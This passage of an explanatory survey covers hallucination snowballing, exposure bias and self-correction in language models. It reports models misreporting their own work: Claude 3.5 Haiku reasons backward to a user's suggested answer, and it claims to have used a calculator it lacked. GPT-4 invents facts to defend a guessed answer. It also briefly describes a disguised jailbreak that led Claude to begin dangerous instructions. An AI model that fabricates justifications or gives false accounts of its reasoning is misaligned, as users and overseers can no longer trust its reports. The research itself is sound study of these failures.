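The cathedral example suggests that the right answer loses because its probability is divided among several wordings. To test this, the researchers compared the strict failures in Qwen3.5-9B with right answers for which M was also at least 0.2. The most likely accepted token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the right answers.

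The two groups differ in the total probability the model gave the right answer (M), although the main text presents them as having the same total. In the appendix, M averages about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the right answers. In a typical failure, the leading wording held about 98% of that total, so most of the difference between the groups comes from how much probability the model gave the right answer overall.

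An intervention supports this reading. The researchers grouped the 50 most likely tokens by answer and chose the group with the highest total probability. This corrected 5.7% of the strict failures in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and 6.7% in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. In the chat versions it corrected only 2.4% and 1.8%, or about four answers in one model and two in the other. Splitting probability among several wordings of the right answer does cause some errors, but in large chat models a single wrong token usually has more probability than all the right wordings combined.

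### What instruction training changes

Comparing chat models with base models separates the effect of instruction training from that of size. The last two columns give the average probability of the wrong token in the strict failures.

| Model | Commitment failures, chat | Commitment failures, base | Wrong token, chat | Wrong token, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16% | 15% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
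| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 42% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 18% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The share of commitment failures is much higher in large models, but it is similar in base and instruction-trained models, so instruction training doesn't explain the increase. Three mid-sized Qwen base models have shares of 2% or less, but these figures aren't comparable with the rest because the models usually start with a line break instead of an answer and got only 1–3% of the questions right.

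The comparison also depends on the threshold. The large base models have more commitment failures than the chat models if M only has to reach 0.1, but fewer if it has to reach 0.4 (27% against 36% in Qwen and 20% against 37% in Llama). This is because instruction training concentrates probability on fewer tokens, including the wrong ones. The last two columns show this effect directly, where the wrong token's dominance increases with size in chat models but stays near 0.3 in base models.

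Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this concentration for whole texts. They calculated the branching factor

B = exp(H)

where H is the average entropy per token. B is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, chat models usually had a branching factor two to five times lower than base models. At the start of a response, the difference could be as large as 12 against 1.2. With only two candidates, a branching factor of 1.2 means that one has about 95% of the probability and the other 5%.

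Much of this seems to depend on how a response begins. When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of a chat model, the base models' branching factor dropped quickly too. They suggest that instruction training mainly steers the model onto predictable paths the base model already contains.

In the bifurcation experiment, fewer prompts would probably split on a large chat model, because the most likely token would be sampled nearly every time. Where that token is wrong, all 20 samples would give the same false answer, and their agreement would make it look more reliable than the 17 to 3 split over Myanmar.

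## A wrong answer and the explanation written to support it

A model that begins an answer with a wrong token often goes on to generate an explanation that supports it. When researchers asked GPT-4 in 2023 whether 9791 is prime, it answered "No" and gave 13 × 751 as the factorization. That product is 9763, and 9791 is prime. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that neither 13 nor 751 divides 9791.

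The example comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave snowballing its name. It uses the term only for a false claim that a model makes in support of a wrong answer but rejects when asked about it separately. The two models it tested are long out of date, so its error rates are only of historical interest.

### Three sets of yes-or-no questions

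Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 questions of each of three kinds. The first kind asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of these flights led from one city to another.

All the questions in each set had the same right answer, so a wrong answer needed a specific false claim to support it, such as a factorisation. The researchers could extract that claim and ask the same model about it in a new session.

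| Question | Right answer | ChatGPT wrong | GPT-4 wrong | False claims ChatGPT rejected | False claims GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number | Always yes | 68% | 75% | 37% | 93% |
| Senator | Always no | 31% | 87% | 64% | 74% |
| Flights | Always no | 82% | 88% | 97% | 94% |

On average, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. (The second figure should be 66%, because the paper gives 98 out of 153 senator claims as 68.6% instead of 64.1%.)

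One answer about senators shows how the explanation adapts to the first word. Asked whether a US senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 said "Yes" and named John P. Hale. It added that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827 and then went to the University of Pennsylvania's law school. When asked separately, it said that Hale's college was Bowdoin. The false answer already included the correct college, and the invented law school attendance made that fact consistent with the "Yes".

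### Why the first word is a guess

GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98%. In those replies, the model had to compute its answer within a single token, which passes through a fixed number of layers. A longer chain of flights takes more consecutive steps to follow. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer cannot solve such problems in one token once they are large enough. The result doesn't establish whether 12 flights are enough, and it doesn't cover the senator questions.

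Random guessing would be right half the time, but GPT-4 was right only 17% of the time. It evidently leaned towards "No" for prime numbers and "Yes" for the other two sets. Because all the questions in a set have the same right answer, leaning towards the wrong one can produce a very high error rate by itself.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three sets on 14 models, telling them to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. GPT-4 was wrong 86% of the time and Llama-3-70B 87%. RedPajama 3B had the lowest error rate, 39%, though it was the smallest model and weak on most of the paper's other tasks. It is unlikely to be better than GPT-4 at identifying primes, so the scores probably reflect each model's tendency towards one answer more than its ability. Mixing questions with opposite correct answers would separate the two.

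The recognition test has a similar weakness. The right answer to a question about a false claim was always "no", so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The models didn't reject everything, since ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factors and GPT-4 confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected true claims. If GPT-4 was biased towards "no" here too, its 87% score overstates how well it could tell false claims from true ones.

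Missing information still doesn't explain many of these errors well. Ravichander and colleagues searched for the senators' real colleges in C4, a public collection of web text that they used as a stand-in for the Llama models' training data, and often found the right college there.

### Trained on other people's text

Zhang and colleagues think snowballing probably results from exposure bias. A model trains on existing text, mostly written by people. In use, it also has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and training gives it little practice at that.

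In ordinary text, someone who answers "No" when asked whether a number is prime, and then gives its factors, has usually found the factors first. The "No" is therefore good evidence that a correct factorisation follows. A model trained on such text learns to produce a factorisation after "No", even when its own "No" was a guess. If the number is prime, any explanation that supports the "No" is false, and the model can only continue truthfully by retracting its answer, which is rare in polished text.

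A model can be consistent without being truthful because it uses the words already in the text to predict what comes next, even if nothing supported those words when it generated them.

### Reasoning before the answer

The obvious remedy is to have the model work through the problem before it answers. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. A mistake in the written steps could still lead to more mistakes. GPT-4 got 58 questions wrong with this prompt, and in 55 of them it made a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature to 0.9 instead hardly helped, and GPT-4 was still wrong 82% of the time.

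Many models released since then reason at length before they answer, without being asked. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ravichander and colleagues tested such models on the three sets, but other experiments suggest that the order of reasoning and answer matters for them too. In *The First Impression Problem* (2025), researchers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a mathematical problem whose answer is 211, and made it skip its reasoning by starting its reply with "The answer is:". It consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25, so a reasoning model apparently still guesses when it has to answer first.

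More reasoning doesn't remove every kind of hallucination. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a reference world, varied how much two recent models reasoned. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with no reasoning and with the most reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1%, mainly because its errors on causal questions rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. Both models already had low error rates without reasoning, so reasoning had much less room to improve them than in 2023.

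Reasoning models have a mixed record on factual questions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1's developers reported better results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more. The paper also identifies two faults relevant to snowballing: some models repeat the same flawed logic in what look like separate attempts, and some give a final answer that doesn't match their reasoning. Writing out steps lets a model do calculations too long to complete within a single token, but it doesn't provide facts the model lacks.

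### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A model's written reasoning can be an explanation for an answer it already has. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. Claude cannot compute this cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8, which leads to 4.

The researchers traced where the 0.8 came from:

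1. Features for "4" picked up the user's suggested answer.
2. Features for "5" picked up the multiplication, both from the prompt and from Claude's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5".
3. These activated features for dividing by 5, and then features for the result of 4 / 5.
4. Those features promoted the digit 8.

Claude had worked backward to get 0.8, then presented it as a step in a forward calculation. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or the division, Claude's response moved away from 0.8.

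With the angle in radians, the real cosine is about 0.755, so the invented value is close enough that a reader who checked it roughly might take it for a rounded calculation. The better evidence that Claude invented it is that when the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed too and ended at the new number each time. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, which Claude can compute, Claude found the root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

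Without a suggested answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. The model therefore seems to use a suggested answer when it has no result of its own. The researchers' graphs can't explain why Claude attended to the suggestion, because the method holds attention fixed. They also chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, so the example shows only that backward reasoning can happen.

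In this case the answer came from the user, whereas in snowballing it comes from the model. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compared the two in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with one of three hints: an expert's opinion, a tag marking the correct choice, or an earlier reply in the model's own voice that already gave the answer. The earlier reply changed the models' answers most often.

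This fits the idea that a model justifies its own text, but the wording of the prompts may also matter. After the earlier reply, the user asked the model to "explain your reasoning", which invites it to justify that reply. With the other hints, the user asked it to think step by step. The models followed hints least often on algebra and most often on commonsense questions, which again suggests that a model relies less on a suggested answer when it can work out its own.

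Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained a classifier on the models' internal states, using cases where the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifier could predict whether the model would switch to the suggested answer about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, could from the finished text. They also found that the suggested option was easy to recover from the states at the start of the reasoning, nearly impossible in the middle and easier again near the end. The reasoning can therefore look independent of the hint even when the model ends on the suggested answer.

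### Attention heads that copy false labels

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) describes one mechanism by which earlier text can override a better answer. The researchers gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, then a new item to label. In some prompts, they consistently swapped the labels. In their toy dataset, for instance, tomato, garlic and kale might all carry the label "sport", and the model had to label "beet".

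"Overthinking the Truth" used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each layer. Correct and false examples in the prompt led to similar accuracy in the early layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. After that point, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones.

With false labels, GPT-J was right 37% of the time on average, and reading its answer at layer 16 raised this to 48%. With correct labels it scored 66%, so stopping early recovered little more than a third of the lost accuracy. That is too little to conclude that the middle layers contain the right answer.

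To find the cause, the researchers looked for attention heads that read the labels of similar earlier examples. They scored each head h at the new item x with

PM_h = Σ_same Att_h(x, y_i) − (1 / (L − 1)) Σ_other Att_h(x, y_i)

Att_h(x, y_i) is the head's attention to the label y_i, and L is the number of possible labels. The first sum covers examples of the same class as x, and the second covers all others. For example, if there are three labels and a head at "beet" puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after vegetables and 0.2 on the other labels combined, its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2, or 0.5. A head that divides its attention equally among the labels of three equally common classes scores 0.

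High-scoring heads began to appear at about the layers where accuracy with correct and false examples diverged. Switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap by 39% on average over 14 datasets, while switching off five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the five heads using only the toy dataset, so the heads evidently copy labels in general. Their outputs also favoured the false label over the correct one, unlike those of random heads.

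Later tests support the pattern across layers more strongly than they support late attention heads as its cause. The researchers who developed the tuned lens found the pattern in other models, including BLOOM-560M. Halawi and colleagues also found it in Llama-2-7B, where stopping at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets. But in GPT-NeoX, the largest model for which they report the comparison, removing the late attention heads slightly lowered accuracy with false labels, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

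Copying the label isn't clearly a mistake here, either. Someone who labels every vegetable "sport" may want the same label for beet. The late heads follow the pattern in the prompt, which is often correct, and have no separate mechanism for checking whether the pattern is true.

### A word planted in the model's reply

Models do not always defend text that appears under their name, which suggests that they do not always treat earlier text as evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on several Claude models. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said that the word was an accident.

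Lindsey then added a vector for the concept of bread to the model's states at the tokens of the original sentence, before the planted reply. The model now often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. In one conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, the reason was so odd that the model backed away from it. In another, it confidently gave a plausible reason.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. A vector for a different word did not have the same effect, nor did a vector for the right word added only after the planted reply. The effect was strongest slightly more than halfway up the network, and it was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

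Lindsey suggests that the model uses its earlier states to determine whether a word was its own. A simpler possible explanation is that adding the concept of bread makes the model process the sentence as if it were about bread, so "bread" becomes a reasonable reply. The model could still repeat the sentence accurately, which shows that it could read the words but doesn't show that its representation of their meaning was unchanged.

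Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's states at one of nine sentences. A simple classifier could identify which sentence, to some extent even in an untrained network. A model that reports such a disturbance may therefore only be detecting an obvious trace. Their task differs from Lindsey's, so this doesn't refute the planted-word result, but it is a related reason to interpret that result with caution.

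On either account, the model compares its reply with its earlier computation and accepts the reply if the two fit. This catches a word that someone else has inserted. It would probably not catch the "No" in GPT-4's answer about 9791, because the states before that word already favoured it. No experiment has tested this prediction directly.

### When models correct themselves

Models do sometimes retract an error. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do it in a few cases, and the small reasoning model in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* usually recovered from an inserted wrong answer if it had room to continue. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much depends on whose error it appears to be. He put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

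blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own, the blind spot is 75%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3.

Part of this gap may come from where the error appears in the conversation. After an error in the user's message, the model still has to generate a reply, but after "The answer is 3." in its own reply, it can stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation.

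Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but did not start doing so without the added word.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and Tsui traces the difference to training data. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in eight datasets. The typical example contained none in ordinary instruction data, but 30 in one large collection of text from reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model text reduced its blind spot by 76%. This is also evidence for exposure bias, since the model improved after training on text that continues after a mistake.

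Tsui found a direction in the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that separates errors in the model's own reply from errors in the user's message. Shifting the state at the end of an error in the reply towards the user's side made the model more likely to correct it. The word "Wait" hardly moved the state along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

The 64.5% applies to planted errors. When Tsui presented models with their own actual mistakes as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues reported 67% and 87%, but their test was easier because they singled out the false claim and asked about it directly. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model check its work in a fresh session so that it reads the text as someone else's. This can help only if the model is able to spot the error.

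A model's position in a sentence can also affect when it corrects itself. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to give dangerous instructions. Claude refused only after finishing its first sentence, and began the next with "However". Features for the start of a sentence had combined with features for harmful requests to make that word more likely. In the middle of the sentence, grammar and consistency with the words already written had made it hard to stop. When the researchers asked for a reply without punctuation, Claude continued the instructions for longer.

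## Long answers in which one false claim makes the next more likely

In the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues described, false claims support an earlier wrong answer. A biography has no single answer for later claims to support, but Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that a false claim near its start still makes later false claims more likely, and that this effect is stronger in larger models.

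The evidence comes from eleven open models in the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With reasoning mode off, the models wrote biographies (the FActScore prompts), answers to broader factual questions (LongFact++), and descriptions of subjects that real users had asked chatbots about. A Claude model split each answer into claims and checked them against web sources.

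### From the first claim to the last

Chakrabarti fitted an equation for the odds that a claim is false:

log( P(false) / P(true) ) = a + b·x + u

Here x is the claim's position, from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end, and b is the slope. The term u varies between answers because some topics are harder than others. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 models on biographies. The end rates are calculated from the start rates and the relative rises.

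| Model | False at the start | False at the end | Relative rise | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97.0% | 98.6% | 1.6% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 95.3% | 5.8% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 92.2% | 38.7% | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 69.2% | 63.2% | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 35.9% | 127.2% | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.8% | 45.5% | 229.6% | 1.65 |

The paper's abstract begins "Bigger language models are less reliable" and reports that the decline within an answer grows up to 39-fold. That factor compares a 229.6% increase in the rate of false claims for Qwen3-32B with a 5.8% increase for Qwen3-1.7B. But if 90.1% of a model's claims are false at the start, that rate can rise by at most 11%, and the rate for Qwen3-0.6B could rise by only 3%. Qwen3-32B does lose much more of its initial accuracy, but even at the end of an answer it makes fewer than half as many false claims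 as the smallest model.

The slope has no such ceiling. If Qwen3-32B had the slope of Qwen3-1.7B, its rate would rise from 13.8% to about 27%, a relative rise of 93%. The actual relative rise is about 2.5 times that, so most of the factor of 39 comes from the different starting points. The slopes also don't increase steadily with model size. The 4-billion-parameter model has the steepest slope in the Qwen3 family, and the larger OLMo-3 model has a flatter slope than the smaller one.

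LongFact++ supports the claim better. Qwen3-0.6B starts with 63% false claims, which leaves room for the rate to rise, and the slope increases from 0.40 in that model to 1.14 in Qwen3-32B. Most of the increase occurs by 4 billion parameters, where the slope is already 1.00. The larger the Qwen3 model, the fewer false claims it makes on these prompts, both at the start and at the end.

### Disagreement with a stronger model

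To explain the decline, Chakrabarti compares each model M with a stronger reference model O, usually a larger one from the same family. For each candidate token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

It is positive when M gives the token more probability than the reference does. Averaged over M's own probabilities, δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its square splits into two parts:

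average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The average of δ is the gap between the models. The standard deviation of δ is the spread, which measures how unevenly the models disagree across the candidates.

Suppose M gives two candidates 90% and 10%, while the reference gives them 50% each. The disagreement is 0.59 for the first and −1.61 for the second, so the average gap is 0.37 and the spread is 0.66. If the reference also gave them 90% and 10%, the average gap and the spread would both be zero. M's own uncertainty, the entropy of its probabilities, is 0.33 in both cases.

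Chakrabarti concludes that the spread has "no model-readable component". By the same reasoning, the average gap can't be read from the model alone. The formula also allows the spread to rise and fall with the model's uncertainty. The spread, the average gap and the model's uncertainty all jump at the first token of the first false claim.

Entropy, the average gap and the spread then fall at different speeds. In the four Qwen3 models up to 8 billion parameters, half of the jump disappears within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens for entropy, 2.5 to 3.1 for the average gap, and 3.4 to 4.6 for the spread. Entropy measures only how predictable the next token is, and the rest of a wrong name, such as "Yangon", is easy to predict after its first piece. The reference model reads the same text but may still expect a different continuation.

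However, claims are usually much more than a few tokens apart. In one set of answers, Qwen3-8B made about 8.5 claims in 256 tokens, or one every 30 tokens. After 30 tokens, less than 1% of the jump in spread would remain. The spread then settles at most 9% above its level before the false claim, while entropy settles 11–45% above its earlier level. The lingering spread is therefore unlikely to carry an error from one claim to the next, but the words of the false claim could, because they stay in the text.

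The spread's half-life also depends on the reference model. With DeepSeek-V3, which comes from a different developer, it was only 0.9 to 2.2 tokens, though still longer than the entropy's half-life in each model.

### How long a run of false claims lasts

Chakrabarti next compared neighbouring claims, using answers that contained both true and false ones.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio |
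|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 |

Suppose that whether a claim in a Qwen3-8B answer is false depends only on whether the previous claim was false. A false claim is followed by another with a probability of 0.50, so runs of false claims have an average length of 1/(1 − 0.50), or two claims. If the probability were always 0.29, as it is after a true claim, runs would average 1/(1 − 0.29), or 1.4 claims. Part of this difference arises because the dependence also raises the overall share of false claims to 0.29/(0.29 + 0.50), or 37%. Independent claims with that error rate would give runs averaging 1.6 claims.

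The influence of a single claim fades quickly in such a chain. The chance that a claim is false is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.29, or about 40%, if the claim two before it was false, and 35% if that claim was true. The chain reaches its long-run error rate within a few claims, so it can't explain an error rate that keeps rising until the end of the answer.

The ratio grows with model size because larger models make fewer false claims after true ones. But from 1.7 billion parameters upward, the difference between the two probabilities stays at 20 or 21 percentage points.

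### Easy and hard topics

Neighbouring claims can also both be false because the model has learned little about the topic. Suppose half of a model's answers are on easy topics, where 15% of claims are false, and half are on hard topics, where 59% are. Suppose also that no claim affects any other. A false claim is then more likely to come from a hard topic, where the next claim is also more likely to be false. Overall, the chance of a false claim is 0.29 after a true one and 0.50 after a false one, the same as in Qwen3-8B.

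Chakrabarti controls for topic difficulty by leaving out answers that are entirely true or entirely false, which lowers the ratio for Qwen3-8B from 2.85 to 1.71. But the sample still includes answers with one false claim in ten and answers with nine in ten, so the topics still differ in difficulty.

The differences in the example are realistic in size. Under the fitted equation for LongFact++, if 35% of the claims in a typical Qwen3-8B answer are false, the share is about 14% in an answer one standard deviation better and 64% in an answer one standard deviation worse. These differences would produce a ratio below 2 in the full sample. The measured ratio was 2.85, so they probably don't fully explain it. Claims about the same detail may also raise the ratio, since one invented event can supply a false date, place and name.

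### Changing an early claim

A better test keeps the topic the same and changes whether an early claim is true. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, did this with biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They made the first sentence false and let the model continue. In the second sentence, the share of correct facts fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the sentences after the first, it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

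They also subtracted each answer's average error rate to remove the effect of topic difficulty. The remaining correlation between errors was about 0.1 for adjacent claims and near zero for claims further apart. The corresponding figure in the Qwen3-8B chain, without that correction, is 0.50 − 0.29, or 0.21.

The planted errors may have been too minor to matter. The researchers moved Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day in their example, and few facts about an actor's career depend on that. A wrong profession might have had a larger effect.

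GPT-4o's biographies still became less accurate as they got longer, from 94.5% correct facts at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it had learned well. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when they asked for 200 words on each of two parts of a life in one answer than when they asked for 400 words on each part in separate answers. Lengthening the text before a section on the person's career hardly changed that section's accuracy.

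Running out of facts could also explain much of the pattern in Chakrabarti's table. A large model can start with reliable facts and then has to use less certain ones, whereas a very small model has few reliable facts even for its first sentence. Models that describe images behave similarly. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that false details appeared earlier when the researchers cropped the image or described part of it in the prompt, both of which leave the model less to describe.

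In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which three models had themselves stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well, leaving 61% of answers free of later errors, compared with 55% for the correct fact.

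Later claims therefore depended on which fact the model had written, but not detectably on whether it was true. The researchers had picked answers in which errors followed, so some of the improvement is also due to selection, as with the worst summaries that Suresh and colleagues chose. When asked separately, the models gave the correct fact in only 2 of the 111 cases, so they had little true information to add to it.

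Errors may spread further in agents that search the web over many steps and then write a report. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links later errors to the earlier ones they seem to depend on. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started such links occurred early in the process. But an early error is followed by more text, so it would be more likely to start a link even if some of the links were accidental.

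### Narrowing the spread

Chakrabarti also tried to reduce false claims by intervening while a model writes. The reference model follows the text and calculates the disagreement at every token. Where it is confident of a token that the writing model underrates, the intervention changes the writing model's probabilities for two tokens:

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp( −λ(δ(x) − μ)² + ν·δ(x) )

Here μ is the average gap. The λ term lowers the probability of candidates whose disagreement is far from average, and ν keeps the average unchanged. Chakrabarti sets λ so that the variance falls to half or three quarters of its original value.

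In six models, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. It fell from 34.6% to 12.8% in Qwen3-8B and from 60.6% to 39.4% in OLMo-3-7B. The answers stayed about the same length, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%. Widening the spread didn't reduce false claims in the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, which suggests that the improvement didn't come just from disturbing the text.

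These figures are probably too high, because most models were tested on only about 20 answers and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model afterwards. The method also needs a stronger model alongside it, and a user who has one could have it write the answer instead. Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling rather than a practical method.

It is also unclear whether the spread itself is responsible. Suppose the writing model gives three candidates 30%, 40% and 30%, and the reference gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. Halving the variance changes the writing model's probabilities to about 6%, 75% and 18%. If the third candidate is false, its probability drops because the reference gives it only 5%. So the intervention uses the reference's knowledge even though the average gap stays the same. In this example it also concentrates the probabilities, as a lower temperature would, but the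 paper doesn't test a lower temperature at the same tokens.

A second version intervenes only in the text between one false claim and the next, and it prevented the second false claim in 21–60% of cases. Selection also inflates this figure, because Chakrabarti used only pairs in which the second claim was false. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented 33–39% of these claims, but about half of all claims that follow a false one are true even without it.

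### A weaker warning from semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is a common way to detect hallucinations. The detector samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. If the answers disagree, the entropy is high and the model is probably guessing.

Chakrabarti measured entropy for individual claims by having a separate model judge whether each of 25 other answers to the same prompt supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. In Qwen3-8B, the average entropy was 0.255 for a false claim that began a run of false claims and 0.167 for the false claims that followed. Entropy fell by 28–34% across four Qwen3 models, and the follow-on errors were almost four times as numerous as the errors that began runs.

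Follow-on errors may have low entropy because most of the 25 other answers never mention a detail from late in the original answer. If 24 of them neither support nor contradict the claim and one supports it, the entropy is 0.168, almost exactly the average for follow-on errors in Qwen3-8B. The first error could also have made the model more certain of what followed, but the 25 other answers don't contain that error.

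Chakrabarti overstates the problem by calling semantic entropy "blind" to these errors. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, and the comparison doesn't include the entropy of true claims at similar positions. Response length can also distort tests of such detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods did.

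### Errors in the history of a long task

Topic difficulty is easier to rule out in a task whose steps are all equally hard. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If each step succeeds with the same probability p, the number of steps that a model completes without error at a success rate s is

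H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. In the experiment, however, accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, even if the previous total was wrong. The model made fewer correct updates when the history contained more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

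This is stronger evidence than the chains of false claims, because only the history changes. But the task is arithmetic with supplied numbers, so the result doesn't show that a false date in a biography makes the next date less reliable. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs and estimated that 20–48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that this estimate is subjective.

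An error can also persist without causing new ones. In Serval's (2026) *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B numbered a long series of records for 8,000 steps without a mistake. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

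Repeated errors can also make a model more certain. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (*Pigeonholing*, 2026) planted wrong answers to a multiple-choice question in models' earlier replies, then asked the same question again. In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the answers fell from 1.16 bits with no planted replies to 0.68 after five and 0.48 after ten. After five planted replies, most of the models' wrong answers repeated the planted one.

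Removing old text can therefore help. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by letting the model see only its most recent turns, which works when the task doesn't depend on anything earlier. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models did better when they started again without seeing their failed program than when they tried to repair it.

### Whether reasoning models escape

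Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. They also suggest that the models may benefit from working out each turn afresh, since the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

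Reasoning protects models less on other tasks. Nam and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to 2,048 reasoning tokens, and planted mistakes lowered its accuracy on spatial problems too. Each planted mistake was a wrong answer to the same question, so the model could copy it, whereas the running total requires a new answer at every turn. One of the three models that Sadi and colleagues tested also reasons before it answers, and it built on its wrong facts as the others did.

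Reasoning seems to help most when a model can check its work. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on tasks where step-by-step computation helps, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. But on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the chat models recovered more often.

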